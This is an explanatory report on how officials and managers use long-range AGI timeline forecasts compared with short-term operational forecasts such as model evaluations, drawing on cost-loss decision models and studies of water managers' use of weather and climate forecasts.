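# How policymakers and managers use long-range AI capability forecasts and short-term operational forecasts

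## Two kinds of forecast and three kinds of use

Governments and companies that regulate, buy or build artificial intelligence (AI) act on information about its future. Some of that information concerns the next weeks or months, including safety test results, projections of demand for computing power, and warnings about new kinds of attack. Some concerns the years and decades ahead, especially the question of when AI will match people at most or all intellectual work, a level researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Decision-makers receive both kinds of information, but they do not act on every forecast they receive.

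Suppose an official in a national AI office receives two documents on the same morning. One is a test report showing that a model a developer plans to release next month can help attackers break into computer networks. The other is a forecast that AGI will probably arrive in the 2030s. The official can use the test report to ask the developer for more safeguards, warn hospitals and power companies, or advise a minister to press for a delay. The AGI forecast is relevant to larger decisions, such as how many evaluators the office trains, whether a ministry starts drafting a law on dangerous models, and what the government seeks from other states. But none of the official's work this month depends on the forecast, and it could wait three months without consequence.

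The test report is an operational forecast, meaning a forecast or warning about the next hours to months that informs a recurring decision. The AGI forecast is a long-range forecast, which looks several years ahead or more (some writers say "long-horizon"). The most obvious difference is lead time, the time between receiving a forecast and the event it concerns. They also differ in whether the decision recurs. Developers release models every few months, so the office can build a routine for test reports and assign somebody to read them, whereas a government may decide only once whether to prepare for AGI. The official can also soon check an operational forecast against what happened, and after a dozen releases knows which testers to trust, but must wait nine years to check a forecast made in 2026 about 2035. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting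 and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, since experts necessarily have no track record on AGI itself.

A model evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do, is harder to classify because it measures present capabilities. It can still serve as a warning because, as Sarma and colleagues describe, a capability first exists inside the company that developed it, later reaches products, and later still affects the economy or national security. Testers who examine a model before release see roughly what its users will be able to do a month later. The lead time is short, the release decision recurs, and events soon show whether the result was right, so in practice an evaluation belongs with the operational forecasts. Sarma and colleagues caution that laboratory tests may fail to establish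 the broad capabilities of greatest concern, which makes a reassuring result less informative than an alarming one. Test results collected over several years can also be used to make long-range forecasts.

### How AI timelines are made

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters make one by surveying experts, pooling a crowd's guesses, extending a measured trend or writing a scenario, and they often combine these methods.

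Surveys are the oldest source of long-range forecasts, and they show most clearly how much a forecast depends on the question asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median estimate was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey one year earlier, the date was 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median date was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap between the two 2023 answers is reasonable, since full automation requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. But adoption is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and Sarma and colleagues treat much of it as an effect of wording.

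On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, many people enter forecasts, and the platform publishes a combined estimate that changes with the news. It scores the forecasts once the answer is known. Because someone must eventually rule on whether AGI has arrived, the platform writes concrete criteria in advance. These criteria set a narrower target that is easier to reach, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates.

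Trend extrapolation starts from measurements. The most widely cited series comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks the task time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a professional an hour. "Time horizon" here does not refer to how far ahead a forecast looks. From 2019 to 2025 the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months, with signs of a faster pace towards the end.

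If the horizon is *H* now and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). METR's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 gave a horizon of nearly five hours. A 40-hour working week is about eight times as long, which takes three doublings. Models would reach it in the autumn of 2027 if each doubling takes seven months, and by the end of 2026 if each takes four. A three-month difference in doubling time therefore moves the date by nine months, and by more for longer horizons. Sarma and colleagues' range for week-long projects runs from late 2026, if the recent acceleration persists, to the late 2020s on the older trend. The method assumes that the trend continues, and forecasters must use their own judgement to get from software tasks to general intelligence.

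Related models extrapolate computing power. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra projected when developers would have enough computing power to match estimates based on the human brain, and gave a median date of around 2050 for AGI. Analysts who later used newer data in similar models got central estimates around 2030.

Scenario writers work forward from the present instead of back from a threshold. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the first few months, and when they reached an ending they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert comments, and later added a second, more hopeful ending. At publication, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later because their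 estimates had a long tail of later dates, so it is a mistake to read the title as an even-odds date. A detailed scenario has an advantage over a bare date because it includes claims about the near future, which can be checked sooner. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded the scenario's first year a little over ten months after it was published.

### Where current timelines stand

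The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a forecast at the late end of the range. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's year for AGI is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

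The panel gave those years on the assumption that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its median estimate of the chance of that happening was 80 per cent. An official who reads the forecast as a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 therefore overstates it. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40 per cent.

The Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues consider its criteria easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI.

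Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo's estimate was 2028 for an "automated coder" able to do an AI laboratory's coding in place of its staff, a much less demanding milestone than AGI. In an interview reported in Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, he gave about a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence, meaning AI that is better, faster and cheaper than people in every field, would arrive by 2029.

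METR's measurements have risen faster than experts expected. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April 2026, the longest horizon at the stricter 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that models now improve about 1.9 times as fast as before on tasks with clear right answers, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). Some of the data behind that estimate is unpublished, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

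It still influenced forecasters. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again. The blogger thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* agreed with the direction but disagreed with the Project about the chance of AI research being fully automated in 2027, which it put at somewhat under 50 per cent. This suggests that the Project's own figure is 50 per cent or higher. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI takes over AI research. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), his interviewer summarised his view as a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, provided nobody slows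 development.

These numbers measure different things and have different dates; the expert panel answered before METR's estimate came out. Some forecasts can't be compared with the others at all. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining the term. But Sarma and colleagues find that even people with similar training, looking at the same data under the same definition, reach very different conclusions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, rates none of them as especially reliable, though Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most had underestimated the speed of progress over the preceding 18 months.

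Forecasts at the early end of the range are also harder to classify as long-range or operational. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the defence news site Defense One in November that superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year. A one-year lead time is hardly long-range, but the forecast feeds no recurring decision, and officials have no run of past cases from which to judge how far to trust it. Acting on it therefore involves most of the difficulties of acting on a forecast about the 2030s.

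### What counts as using a forecast

Scholars of government have argued since the 1970s over what it means for officials to "use" research, and their distinctions also apply to forecasts. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes the best-known scheme, Carol Weiss's.

Instrumental use, in the strict sense, means that a forecast changes a decision. For example, an AI office hires thirty evaluators instead of the planned ten because a timeline has persuaded its head that far stronger models will come before the next budget. Conceptual use means that a forecast changes how people understand a problem, but not any identifiable decision. A legislator who thought of AI as a copyright matter reads a scenario and begins to ask who controls the models, but votes as she would have anyway. Symbolic use means citing a forecast to justify a decision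 already favoured, as when a minister who has long wanted subsidies for data centres mentions "AGI by 2030" in the speech announcing them. Weiss called this use tactical, and other scholars reserve "symbolic" for collecting information with no real intention of heeding it. The National Research Council views such citation more favourably than most scientists do, arguing that opponents find it harder to ignore an argument backed by evidence.

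Showing instrumental use requires something like a dated plan from before the forecast, a changed plan after it, and no other event that explains the change. A rule that ties an action to a forecast in advance is stronger evidence. Shifts in AI timelines offer another test. Some prominent forecasters pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. A budget based on those dates should have changed with them, or its owners should be able to explain why it didn't. Conceptual use would show up in interviews before and after the forecast, or in new questions at hearings and new terms in strategy papers. Signs of symbolic use are that the position is older than the forecast and that it stays the same when a forecast moves the other way.

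The National Research Council concludes that the boundaries between kinds of use blur in practice, and that officials themselves probably cannot say exactly how they used a piece of knowledge. A citation in a white paper could reflect any of the three kinds, so it does not show how a forecast was used. A missing citation is little evidence that the forecast went unused, because an idea can shape a policy long after people have forgotten its source.

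Weiss's work gives some reason to expect the two kinds of forecast to be used differently. Her 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists the conditions under which research directly settles a decision. The decision must be well defined, depend at least partly on information, and have people with the authority to make it. Clear findings must reach those people while they are deciding, and must not conflict with strong political interests. The test report on next month's model meets most of these conditions, but the AGI forecast meets almost none. Weiss found direct effects mostly on "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions". In her account, research usually changes how officials see a problem, and Conaway, who recommends her 1977 article, also thinks conceptual use is far more common than instrumental use. But Weiss was writing about social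 science, and forecasts that give a date may be used differently from the research she studied.

No known study has compared how the same AI decision-makers use the two kinds of forecast. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because officials learn little from a probability alone about whether a given action would change it, but they synthesised published work and did not measure use. The closest evidence they cite is a set of 2024 wargames in which players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had. This suggests that timelines can change recommendations in an exercise, but the players had no real budgets to defend or reporting deadlines to meet. Evidence about decisions made under those pressures has to come from people who have worked with forecasts for longer,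 such as users of weather and climate forecasts and the staff of government forecasting programmes, and from what officials, regulators and AI developers have said and done.

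## When a forecast is worth acting on

Weather researchers have studied for about a century when a forecast justifies an expensive precaution. Their basic tool is the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 article by Anders Ångström. The model applies to any decision where someone can pay now to prevent a possible loss later, so officials can also use it to decide when to act on a forecast about AI.

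The model depends on a distinction between a forecast's quality and its value. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) defines quality as how well a forecast matches events, and value as the benefit decision-makers get from using it. He writes that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing decisions (quoted in Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*). Value in this sense requires instrumental use, so an accurate forecast that changes nobody's decision has no value.

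### The cost-loss model

Suppose a road authority must decide each evening whether to grit the roads. Gritting costs *C* whether or not ice forms. If ice forms on untreated roads, the authority loses *L*. When the probability of ice is *p*, not gritting costs *pL* on average. Gritting is cheaper when *pL* > *C*, so the authority should grit whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, the ratio of cost to loss.

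The ratio of a precaution's cost to the loss it would prevent is often low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.125 for winter road-gritting, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry. At a ratio of 0.125, a road authority should grit on an evening with a 15 per cent chance of ice, even though no ice will form on 85 out of 100 such evenings. So a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary does not show that the decision was wrong.

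To measure what a forecast adds, Richardson compares it with what the user would do without one. A user who knows only that ice forms on a fraction *o* of evenings can always grit, at an average cost of *C*, or never grit, at an average cost of *oL*, and will choose the cheaper policy. With perfect forecasts the user would grit only when ice was coming and would pay *oC* on average. If *E* is the average expense, the value of a real forecast is its saving as a share of the largest possible saving:

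*V* = (*E* without forecast − *E* with forecast) / (*E* without forecast − *E* with perfect forecast)

A perfect forecast has a value of 1, one that does no better than the fixed policy has a value of 0, and one that does worse has a negative value.

The same forecast can be valuable to one user and worthless to another. In Richardson's study of rain forecasts five days ahead, a single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio (the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents) near 0.3 up to 40 per cent of the value of perfect forecasts, but gave nothing to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Forecasts that stated a probability helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at their own threshold. The statement "AGI will arrive by 2030" has the same weakness as the yes-or-no forecast, because it gives no probability and an official with a cheap precaution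 should act at a lower probability than one with an expensive precaution.

Overall accuracy scores can hide these differences. Richardson's other example is heavy rain, which fell on only 2 per cent of occasions. The forecasts' Brier skill score, a standard measure that weights all cost-loss ratios equally, was just 0.06, where 0 means no skill. Yet users with cheap protection got up to about 60 per cent of the value of perfect forecasts. A forecast of a rare and very damaging event can be worth using even when its overall score is poor.

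### Building now or waiting for a warning

A hypothetical AI agency can build a testing team now at a cost of 20. If a dangerous capability arrives, the team will prevent a loss of 200. The agency should build the team if it thinks the chance of the capability arriving is above 20/200, or 10 per cent.

Suppose the agency puts the chance of the capability arriving at 8 per cent. It does not build the team, because its expected loss of 0.08 × 200 = 16 is less than the team's cost of 20. It then considers commissioning a long-range forecast, which it expects to give 4 per cent with probability 0.8 and 24 per cent with probability 0.2. These average to the agency's current 8 per cent. If the forecast is 4 per cent, the agency still does not build and expects to lose 8. If it is 24 per cent, the agency builds the team for 20. Its expected cost with the forecast is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.4, so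 the forecast is worth 16 − 10.4 = 5.6. With perfect foresight, the agency would build only in the 8 per cent of cases where the capability arrives, at an expected cost of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, which would save 14.4. The forecast saves 5.6 of that 14.4, or 39 per cent by Richardson's measure.

A forecast has value for a decision only if it can move the probability across the threshold for acting. If the forecast could come back only at 7 or 9 per cent, the agency would not build the team either way, so the forecast would not help it decide. It also would not help an agency that already put the chance at 40 per cent and expected the forecast to fall between 30 and 50, because that agency would build the team regardless.

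Suppose that model evaluations reliably give a late warning, and that the agency can respond with an emergency measure costing 10, such as restricting access to the model. The agency pays for this measure only if the warning comes. If the measure prevents 50 of the loss, an agency that waited will pay 10 and lose the remaining 150 when the capability arrives. Waiting then costs 160*p* on average, and the threshold for building the team rises to 20/160, or 12.5 per cent. If the measure instead prevents 180, waiting costs only (10 + 20)*p* = 30*p* on average, and the threshold rises to 20/30, or 67 per cent.

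| | No late warning | Emergency measure prevents 50 | Emergency measure prevents 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of having waited, if the capability arrives | 200 | 160 | 30 |
| Threshold for building the team now | 10% | 12.5% | 67% |
| Expected cost at 8%, without the long-range forecast | 16 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| Expected cost with the long-range forecast | 10.4 | 9.1 | 2.4 |
| Value of the long-range forecast | 5.6 | 3.7 | 0 |

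When protection prevents only part of a loss, Richardson's threshold is likewise the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting can prevent. In the example, the early team saves only the loss that the emergency measure would not prevent, plus the cost of the measure. If the measure costs *c* and prevents a loss of *S*, the agency should build early when *p* > *C*/(*L* − *S* + *c*). If *S* is more than 190, this threshold is above 100 per cent, so no long-range forecast could justify building the team early.

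Good operational information can replace a long-range forecast. It may be sensible for an official to ignore AI timelines if a test report will arrive in time to act on and the response to it works well.

### Lead time and preparation time

The late warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare the emergency measure. Suppose the warning comes one month before the capability causes damage, but the measure takes six months to prepare. The measure then prevents nothing, the threshold falls back to 10 per cent, and the agency has to rely on the long-range forecast.

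Many government measures take much longer than six months. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers can carry between jobs need years of legislative and administrative work, while rapid automation could displace workers suddenly. A government that waits for the first wave of redundancies will have a clear warning, but it won't have these measures ready. A developer that can switch off a feature within an hour, however, has little need for a forecast of how people will misuse it in 2030.

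Preparation time also determines whether a change in an AI timeline matters. Sarma and colleagues think the late-2025 shift in Kokotajlo's forecast, from about 2027 to about 2030, has limited operational consequence. That is true for measures the government would start immediately under either date. But if a law takes three years from first draft to first inspection and officials start drafting in early 2026, inspections would begin in early 2029, which is soon enough only under the later forecast.

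Hurricane planners face the same problem over a period of days. In the basic cost-loss model, a user decides once whether to protect. In Regnier and Harr's *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, the user can protect now or wait for the next forecast, which comes every six hours. Waiting brings better information, but preparation becomes more expensive as the storm approaches. The planner should therefore prepare when *C* < *pL* − *W*, where *W* is the value of waiting. The planner calculates *W* by finding the best choice at the last decision point, then at each earlier one in turn. Regnier and Harr's *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (2006) estimates that planning for future forecasts in this way could reduce expected costs by up to 8 per cent in examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas.

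Planners who need a long time to prepare must accept many false alarms. Emptying a city can take days, so officials have to order an evacuation while a hurricane's path is still uncertain. According to *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, officials who want at most a 10 per cent chance of failing to evacuate in time must expect at least 76 per cent of their evacuations to be unnecessary, and more than 90 per cent in some places. Faster preparation reduces false alarms. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, found that in some regions where evacuation decisions need 48 to 72 hours of lead time, every six hours cut from it can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10 per cent.

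An AI agency could shorten its preparation time in a similar way by signing standby contracts with outside testers and drafting the emergency order in advance, instead of building the full testing team. These steps cost much less than the team and make a late warning more useful. But the agency cannot calculate the value of waiting as hurricane planners do, because they can use decades of storm tracks to estimate how much a forecast will improve by tomorrow, and no comparable record exists for AI. The warning may also come after the danger has begun. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, so a test just before public release may give no lead time against theft or misuse inside the company.

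### What the example leaves out

The example treats a loss in ten years as equal to a loss tomorrow. If the agency discounts future losses at 5 per cent a year, a loss of 200 in ten years counts as about 123 today, and the first threshold rises from 10 to about 16 per cent. Discounting weakens the case for acting on a long-range forecast, even if the forecast is accurate.

The example also assumes a perfect warning, which makes waiting look better than it is. Suppose evaluators miss the capability one time in five. If the capability arrives, the average cost to an agency that waited, with the stronger emergency measure available, is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 200 = 64, and the threshold falls from 67 to 31 per cent. False alarms would lower the threshold a little further, because the agency would sometimes pay for an emergency measure it did not need.

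The loss is probably the hardest number to estimate. If it were 2,000 instead of 200, the threshold without a late warning would drop to 1 per cent, and almost any credible forecast would justify the team. People who argue that AI policy should assume short timelines, because preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early, are in effect claiming that *C*/*L* is very low.

Richardson shows that losses do not have to be measured in money for the model to work, as long as the user can say which outcomes they prefer and which gambles between them they would accept. This also helps with one-off decisions, where a long-run average means little. A user who especially fears the worst outcome should act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*, and Richardson thinks most users are probably like this. But his results cover two actions and two outcomes whose consequences do not change over time.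 An AI agency has many possible measures, and the damage a capability can do depends on the defences in place when it arrives.

### Why skill is harder to establish at long range

The rule *p* > *C*/*L* works only if the agency can trust the forecast's probability, meaning that events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters compare past forecasts with what happened and correct the probabilities if they find a consistent error. The Australian research centre CAWCR warns that even then, a user may get less value than past results suggest if conditions change or the sample of past cases is too small. Both problems are severe for long-range AI forecasts.

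A daily weather forecast produces about 3,650 results in ten years, while a ten-year forecast produces one. Luck has a large effect on small samples. Even if a forecaster's 10 per cent forecasts are perfectly reliable, the observed frequency over *n* independent cases has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/*n*), which is 5 percentage points for 36 cases. Telling a true 10 per cent from 12.5 per cent, the difference between the first two thresholds in the example, takes nearly 600 cases at the usual level of confidence. AI forecasts provide less information than the same number of independent cases, because one strong new model can raise the scores on many tests at once.

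Showing that a forecast has skill also requires a baseline to compare it with. For ice or hurricanes, a simple baseline is how often the event has happened before. AGI has never happened, so its historical frequency is zero, which doesn't help us judge whether a forecast of 20 or 60 per cent is better.

Definitions and measures can change or become uninformative before a forecast falls due. For example, Sarma and colleagues report that on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent when the test appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to the level of human experts. Later models score so near the top that the test hardly distinguishes between them. A ten-year forecast of progress on MMLU made in 2020 would have relied on a measure that stopped being informative after three or four years.

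The closest thing to a long-run record is an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI, cited by Sarma and colleagues. It found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' predictions, or from predictions that had already failed. But most of the 95 were informal and vague, so they are weak evidence about today's more careful methods. Even a clear result may be hard to interpret, because forecasts can affect events. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. A forecast of disaster, on the other hand, may look wrong because somebody acted on it to prevent the disaster.

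### How AI forecasts have done so far

Forecasts for one to three years ahead can be checked against results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, worked with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest to compare 421 people's forecasts for 2025 with what happened. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were very interested in AI and expected rapid progress, so they are not typical of the people who advise governments.

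| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
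| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's median forecasts were more accurate than an assumption of no change on all five tests and on revenue, but less accurate on public concern. They therefore showed some skill, at least against an easy baseline. The median was almost exactly right on two tests and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and that others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date, but growth of about 4.8 times in a year would have surprised most participants anyway.

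The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Forecasters gave a 60 per cent chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and a 65 per cent chance of the same rise in model autonomy, and both happened. These ratings matter more to an AI agency than most test scores because they are closer to the capabilities it would have to respond to. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved even though the forecast covered only one year, because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025.

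Results for longer periods come from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given it 24.6 per cent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3 per cent and experts at 8.6 per cent.

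The same experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. Their caution did not extend to all technology, so adding a fixed correction for it to every forecast would have made some forecasts worse.

Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate, but there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule. This result is disappointing by the strict definition of skill, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. A no-change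 rule would probably have done badly on AI tests, where scores rose quickly.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports similar results for an earlier set of 69 resolved AI questions, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Metaculus's combined forecasts underestimated progress on tests of AI performance but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. About 70 per cent of the forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. But their average score was 0.7, well below the 2.17 for all the platform's questions with numerical answers. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those for less than a year, but the questions that looked more than six years ahead were not yet due.

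Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027* has two limits as a track record. The graders helped write the scenario, and its first year comes before the stage that matters most to its conclusion, when AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. A good grade for 2025 would show that the scenario started from an accurate view of current trends, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether the acceleration will follow.

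### From one year to ten

Good one-year forecasts show that forecasters can read current trends, which is enough for many operational decisions. An agency deciding how many cybersecurity evaluators it needs next year could reasonably have used the survey's forecast for Cybench, provided it allowed for an error of 20 points. Over ten years, a small error in the estimated rate of progress compounds into a very large one. METR's task time horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. These projections differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and more than 7,000 after ten. Both might seem fairly accurate after a year, even though at least one must be far off after ten.

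A ten-year forecast also depends on assumptions that a one-year forecast barely tests, such as that the trend will continue and that better test scores lead to more useful machines. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. One of their main disagreements is about how well test scores measure progress towards machines that can do every job.

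An official cannot choose between AI timelines by picking the person with the best record over one to three years. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. A bad short-term record is somewhat more informative when the long-range forecast depends on the same reasoning. For example, someone who expects AGI to be distant because they think mathematics will remain too hard for AI should have reconsidered after the Olympiad result.

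An official may not need to choose between forecasters who disagree, because their forecasts can lead to the same decision. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and experts gave 9 per cent. If a precaution is worth taking only above 20 per cent, neither forecast justifies it. If the threshold is 5 per cent, only the experts' forecast does, so the official has to decide whom to trust. The question will resolve in 2030, too late to help with any precaution that must be ready by then.

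## What users of weather and climate forecasts do

Water managers receive forecasts for the next few hours, the coming week, the coming season and the decades ahead. Social scientists have been asking them since the 1990s which of these they use and why, so they are probably the best-studied group that receives forecasts at several lead times.

Most of this research concerns seasonal climate forecasts, which give the probability that the coming months will be wetter, drier, warmer or cooler than usual. These forecasts improved greatly between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, as scientists learned to observe and model El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather in many parts of the world. Few water managers had adopted the forecasts by the late 1990s, although forecasters had expected them to do so early and eagerly.

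### Water managers in three American regions

*Weather Forecasts are for Wimps* (Rayner, Lach and Ingram, 2005) examines why water managers in Southern California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington DC area made little use of seasonal forecasts. It draws on over 120 interviews at federal agencies, regional bodies, water and wastewater companies and emergency services. The paper calls seasonal forecasts "short-term climate forecasts" because a season is short by the standards of climate science, but it was a long time to the managers. Operators of reservoirs and treatment plants in all three regions said that a forecast for the next few hours gave them enough time to switch pumps on or off, call in staff or release water.

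Most interviewees made extensive use of weather forecasts for less than three days ahead, which they described as highly reliable and crucial to their decisions. Few used seasonal forecasts, and the reason they gave most often was poor reliability, though only one interviewee knew directly how well those forecasts had performed. Several wanted at least 90 per cent confidence but could not explain why. At the time, seasonal forecasts were right slightly more than half the time about whether conditions over several states would be above, near or below the monthly average. If the three outcomes were equally likely, a random guess would be right a third of the time, so the forecasts probably had some skill, but they were much less reliable than these interviewees wanted.

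Managers also tended to think the forecasts would suit other kinds of users. Water suppliers recommended them to hydroelectric generators, the generators thought emergency managers would benefit, and the emergency managers were sure irrigators would. The irrigators had the most freedom to act on a forecast, but they already used seasonal forecasts from other sources and wanted five or more years of evidence that the new ones were better.

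Rayner and colleagues chose interviewees for their knowledge, partly by asking each one to suggest others, so their sample cannot show how common it was not to use forecasts. A survey in Oregon by Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues gives some idea. Only two of 48 emergency managers used seasonal forecasts to help decide whether to act before a flood season, despite a strong connection between seasonal climate and flooding.

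### How institutions keep forecasts out

Poor reliability alone could hardly explain why managers rejected the forecasts if they did not know how reliable the forecasts were. Rayner and colleagues therefore looked for causes in how water agencies work.

American agencies have traditionally dealt with bad weather by building infrastructure. Each agency on the Potomac, the main source of Washington's water, plans for the worst drought on record. If its reservoirs can supply the city through that drought, the agency gains little from knowing whether next summer will be dry. Some managers thought replacing leaky pipes would improve their systems far more than using forecasts would.

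The managers also had strong reasons to avoid trying anything new. Customers expect water whenever they open a tap, and managers judged their own success by the absence of complaints. They described the consequences of innovation roughly as follows:

| | Established procedures | Innovative methods |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | Low visibility: "business as usual" | Low visibility: "why bother?" |
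| Bad outcome | Modest visibility: "soon forgotten" | High visibility: "heads will roll" |

A manager with these incentives may reject a forecast that would benefit the agency. Suppose the manager gets five times as much blame for a failure if they departed from the usual procedure to use the forecast, and no credit for a success either way. The manager then gains from using the forecast only if it cuts the chance of failure by more than 80 per cent. Under the cost-loss model, the agency could gain from using the same forecast even if the improvement were much smaller.

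A public warning can reverse these incentives. Some emergency managers told the interviewers that they would need proof of a forecast's accuracy before taking emergency measures. But during the 1997 El Niño they had sandbagged buildings and plugged holes in manhole covers because the public was worried. Once a forecast of disaster is widely known, a manager risks more blame for ignoring it than for acting on it. Rayner and colleagues conclude that managers will then act on predictions with probabilities as low as 50 per cent.

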